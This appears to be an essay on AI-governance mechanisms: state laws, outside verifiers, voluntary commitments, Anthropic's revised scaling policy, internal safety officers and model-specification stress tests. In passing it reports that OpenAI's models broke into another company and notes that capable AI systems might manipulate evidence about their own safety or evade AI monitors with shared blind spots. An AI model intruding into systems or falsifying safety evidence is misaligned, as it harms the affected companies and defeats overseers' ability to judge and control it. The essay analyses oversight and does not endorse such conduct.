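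Ziosi and the other contributors call SB 53 a first step. Among other things, they think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. Until it does, the state will mostly have to trust companies because it will have limited means of checking what they say.

Even a compulsory test depends on the powers and capacity of the agency that runs it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a separate proposal, under which the federal testing centre CAISI would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose five companies release four models each in a year, and CAISI can finish only 12 evaluations in time. The other eight models would be released without a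 completed evaluation, and a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could submit its model when the queue was longest.

Testing is also expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used $400,000 worth of AI usage, on credits that OpenAI paid for, to investigate the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company. A verifier that can't afford to work without help from the company it is investigating is in a weak position, though this doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI. California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Certification could exclude verifiers with serious conflicts of interest, but it can't provide tests that don't yet exist. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) points out that AI systems are changing faster than the methods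 for evaluating them.

Few people understand these systems well, so the same people will often move between writing the rules, checking the companies and working for them. The Carnegie report discloses that, after finishing work on it, one author joined Anthropic, another joined a California state agency and an adviser joined OpenAI. Such moves don't prove that oversight is lax. American states whose bank examiners more often left for jobs in finance supervised banks more strictly.

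### Employers who decided whether a law covered them

New York City has already tried a law based on disclosure and outside audits. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers who use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants. Every year they must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that the tool is being used.

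For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers published no audit, but they may not have broken the law. Some may not have used automated tools at all. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tools, because it applies only to those that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this normally means that the tool's score must be the only criterion or count for more than any other.

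Suppose the law covers an employer that gives the software's score a weight of 45%, the interview 40% and references 15%. A second employer buys the same software but swaps the first two weights, and so falls outside the law, although the score may still decide who gets many of the jobs. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and don't have to tell anyone what they decided. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

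The city's enforcement agency did not do much better. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported that the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Some of those might turn out not to be violations, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that an enforcement agency can interpret a law differently from what its text says.

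An AI law can avoid part of this problem by making its scope easy to check. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would cover models capable of causing catastrophes, with revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. A company can't dispute its revenue as easily as it can dispute whether its model is capable enough. Companies that are clearly covered would still have to make the harder judgment of whether their models are dangerous.

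### Promises to the White House

Voluntary promises have left outsiders with even less to check. In 2023 the White House began collecting commitments from AI companies, and sixteen eventually signed. They promised, among other things, to test models before release and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

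The low security scores show that the public had no way of knowing whether the weights were protected. They may have been, since a company has good reasons not to describe its security measures in public. An inspector bound by confidentiality could check those measures without publishing the details, which is a fairly strong argument for giving someone outside the company access.

Companies have continued to make voluntary promises. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leading labs signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 in which they agreed to police themselves. No new law had followed by early December.

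### A law that could stop training

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants Congress to go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development.

*AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) describes these in more detail. Companies would have to assess the risks of models they use only internally, since a model could be stolen or go wrong before release. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for specified dangers. The government could block a release or even a training run, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, as some bank examiners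 do.

Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply. A simple example shows why this might matter. Suppose there are two AI companies, and each loses 6 if it waits before using a new model. Each company that waits also makes the world safer, which is worth 4 to each of them. If only one company waits, it gains 4 and loses 6, leaving it worse off by 2. If both wait, each gains 8 and loses 6, leaving it better off by 2. Neither has a reason to go first, so both would like a law that makes them wait.

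Anthropic's conduct fits this example quite well. Amodei, its chief executive, recommends that all companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, acting alone, has adopted a wait of 14 days, about a fifth of what he recommends, though it may lengthen this.

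David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed costs and small ones can't. The arithmetic partly supports him. If compliance costs 20 million dollars a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns 20 billion and half of revenue for one that earns 40 million. Revenue thresholds like those Anthropic proposed in June would spare the smaller company. But as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which people can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting small developers would answer much of Sacks's objection but wouldn't reduce that danger.

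Others doubt Amodei for the opposite reason. In September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Amodei had compared independent monitoring by METR to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This was a good objection to voluntary monitoring, but it is much weaker against the November plan, which would let the government stop a training run. However, Congress has not passed that plan, and current monitoring is still voluntary.

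Evaluators may disagree even when penalties back them. Bank supervisors had legal powers and a common rating scale, but federal examiners still rated the same banks more harshly than state examiners did. If each AI company had its own resident evaluators, some would probably be stricter than others, and evaluators who spent years in one company might come to share its view of what is normal. Rotating evaluators between companies would help with both problems and show which ones were stricter. But the companies would have to trust evaluators not to carry secrets to a competitor.

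A legal threshold would still contain general words. The agency would have to decide whether a model was too dangerous for its safeguards, which is the judgment OpenAI made about Astra. The agency would have the advantage of earning nothing from the launch, but it might be too cautious, for the same reason a drug regulator might be.

### Anthropic replaces a promise with an explanation

Until version 3 dropped the commitment in February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said the company would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

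Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, so reaching one did little to persuade governments or other companies to act. American politics had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that later thresholds would require. For example, the research organisation RAND had described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and said that nobody could currently reach it.

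Anthropic also argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. If so, waiting alone would make the world less safe, and the company in the earlier example would give up 6 for a benefit below zero.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that declaring a threshold crossed could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. A company in that position will look hard for evidence that it hasn't crossed the threshold. Milder consequences make it easier for the company to be honest, but they also mean that the admission does less to protect anyone.

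#### What the new policy requires

Anthropic has amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times since February. *Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. The much stronger security at higher thresholds is now a recommendation for the whole industry, not a promise by Anthropic.

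In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain how large the remaining risk is and why the benefits justify it. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

| Decision under version 3.4 | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the risk assessment is adequate and work can continue | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
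| The same, if the case relies heavily on the risks other companies already pose | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve |
| How to interpret the policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who reviews a Risk Report from outside | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval |
| Whether to change the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust |

The Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can elect some of its directors. Since April it has been able to demand an outside review of any Risk Report. Otherwise, the policy requires a review only if a model is "highly capable" and the published report leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. People at Anthropic or the Trust decide whether both conditions are met. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after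 the company has acted.

"Highly capable" is also harder to apply than it looks. A model can qualify if AI doubles the pace of AI progress, which under the policy means progress must be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, and also twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That may be further from the threshold than it sounds, because progress must pass both tests.

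Suppose the best earlier rate was 10 units a year, and this year's progress was 12 with AI but would have slowed to 6 without it. AI has doubled the pace, but progress is only a fifth faster than the old record, so the model doesn't meet the threshold. Anthropic confirmed this reading in its July amendment, explaining that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady pace would not show. That reason is sensible, but outsiders will still find it difficult to tell whether a company that rewords its own threshold is clarifying it or changing what it requires.

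#### Whether a promise binds its author

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when deciding whether to support the company. As evidence, he quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic as Odysseus was bound to the mast. In Zvi's view, only "statements of intent" remain.

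The old text was less strict than this suggests. Version 2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and every version said the company could revise the policy. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitment was always conditional, though they accept that Anthropic gave a different impression and failed to correct it. Both sides seem partly right, because Anthropic followed the wording of a document it was free to change, but benefited from readers who thought the document was stricter.

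Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still face consequences for breaking its word. This is reasonable, because if a company can break a promise without consequences, people can't rely on its next promise to predict what it will do.

A company that can rewrite its own rules will sometimes do so after failing to follow them. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months (Anthropic, 2026). The delay was harmless, and rushed tests may well be worse than late ones. A less open company might not have reported the lapse. But a regulator would not normally let a factory that missed a deadline choose the next one.

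Williams and Freund initially viewed version 3 negatively but came to see it more positively, mostly because they value the Risk Reports and think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. The first worry is reasonable, because staff in Copenhagen ticked off many more surgical checks than cameras showed them making.

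Since then Anthropic has shown some restraint that its policy didn't clearly require. According to The Straits Times, it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. In October it also agreed to independent assessment by METR. Zvi had promised to admit error if Anthropic paused for an extended period at real cost. Six weeks probably falls short of that, but it is more than someone who expected only statements of intent would have predicted.

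### Who has authority inside the company

All these remedies depend on people inside the company who notice problems and can act on them. Outsiders see what staff show them, and an executive who signs a Risk Report relies on the experts who drafted it.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and three colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics. The interviewees found it hard to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Their work was difficult to measure, while colleagues were rewarded for results that were easy to count. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and people who objected to a product often did so at their own risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict most of this. The interviewees may have had grievances, and the study can't show how often they were right about a product, but it suggests that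 a company can employ ethics staff without giving them much influence.

A review of research on responsible AI practice in industry, published in August 2026, warns of symbolic compliance, the problem that Edelman described among American employers. A company can copy the title of safety officer as easily as it can copy an equal opportunity office. Such posts can still be useful, since American workplaces that made someone responsible for progress did better than those that relied on training. Whether a post makes a difference probably depends on what the person holding it can do.

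Anthropic's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer considerable formal authority, including approval of relevant decisions to train or release models. Staff can report breaches anonymously. If a report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. At least 200 employees see the Risk Reports without redactions, so the company would find it hard to publish a conclusion that its experts thought was false. Williams and Freund suggest Anthropic could also promise a minimum number of staff for its safety goals and require the board to approve the release of very capable models.

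The main objection is that a company can take back the authority it gives. OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team while the summer's decisions were being made, though it denies this. An officer whom the chief executive can dismiss has little protection in a serious disagreement. Weber saw that rules against arbitrary dismissal make officials more independent, and a law could give safety staff the same protection.

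Outsiders could learn more from an officer's record than from the job description. They would want to know how often the officer had delayed a launch, how often executives had overruled the officer, and what happened to the officer's career afterwards. Companies rarely publish any of this. Outsiders also can't tell whether an officer who has never delayed anything works for a very careful company or has no real authority.

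### Rules inside the model

AI companies can also write rules for the models themselves in a model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave and that they use in training. This seems to avoid many of the problems of human officials, because a model doesn't get tired or hope for a promotion, and a company can run the same model in every office.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025), by Jifan Zhang and colleagues, examined how AI models respond when the rules conflict. The researchers wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two values. For example, a user might ask for a pricing plan that would raise profits but treat poorer customers worse. They gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models' answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 of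 the requests.

Some of this is unsurprising, since the companies have different specifications and may want different behaviour. Comparing five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification is more useful. On requests where these models disagreed sharply, all five broke the specification between 5 and 13 times as often as on other requests. Zhang and colleagues traced many disagreements to principles that contradicted each other or didn't say enough to settle the case. The three AI models they asked to judge whether answers complied also often disagreed, because they interpreted the same passages differently.

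The models had the same text, and workload couldn't explain their differences, yet they disagreed where the text didn't settle the answer, as H. L. A. Hart would have expected. But the researchers had searched for hard cases, so their figures don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. The five OpenAI models also differed in age and training, which could explain some of the disagreement.

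A company can use such disagreements to find the weak points in its specification before users do. It could run thousands of awkward cases overnight, which no council can do with a rule about vehicles in a park, then fix the wording and run them again. This would improve the rules for the model's everyday conduct, but it wouldn't settle whether the company should release the model.

Companies may nevertheless use models to help with that decision. Anthropic plans to keep central records of its important development work and have AI search them for suspicious conduct by staff or other AI systems. An AI monitor could read far more than any human inspector. However, copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so a thousand copies may be little better than one, as with the panel of reviewers whose errors were correlated. Anthropic's policy warns that very capable systems might manipulate the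 evidence about their own safety.

### What inspectors and hospitals can teach AI companies

Most of the good evidence about rules comes from people who repeatedly make the same kind of decision. King County's trial of peer review and the Ontario checklist study each covered tens of thousands of cases or more, but an AI company might make only four major release decisions a year.

Each company would make too few decisions for anyone to measure its leniency in the usual way. Suppose one company would hold back 40% of models and another 60% of the same kind. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need about 95 decisions from each. At four a year, collecting them would take nearly 24 years, and by then the companies and their models would have changed too much to be comparable with those at the start.

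Outcomes are an even bigger problem. A hospital that stops giving antibiotics on time will soon see more infections. But a company that accepts a 2% risk of catastrophe with each release has about a 92% chance of getting through four releases without one (0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92), and its record will then look the same as that of a company that took no risk. NASA relied on such a record when it kept flying the shuttle for years despite damage to its seals. The shuttle programme is probably a closer comparison for AI companies than the restaurant kitchen, though it is a single case and scholars still disagree about how to interpret it.

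The size of an effect is unlikely to carry over from one setting to another. Peer review, for example, probably won't help AI evaluators by the same amount as it helped food inspectors. Findings about how judgment goes wrong are more likely to apply, especially those that appear in very different settings, such as consistent differences between experts who use the same scale.

AI companies also have an advantage over hospitals, because any number of reviewers can examine the same model, whereas a surgeon can't repeat an operation on the same patient. Evaluators with access to several companies could prepare a file on one model, remove its maker's name, and ask reviewers at each company to decide separately whether the model crosses a common threshold. The reviewers could then discuss their answers, as King County's inspectors did. Ten such files would be enough to reveal a large disagreement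 about what the threshold means, though far too few to measure a small one.

Such an exercise would have its own weaknesses. Reviewers might recognise a famous model. They would also know that they lose nothing by calling a competitor's anonymous model dangerous, whereas the same verdict on their own company's next product could cost it months of sales. Comparing reviewers' answers in the exercise with their companies' later decisions on similar evidence would give a rough idea of how much the risk of lost sales affects those decisions.
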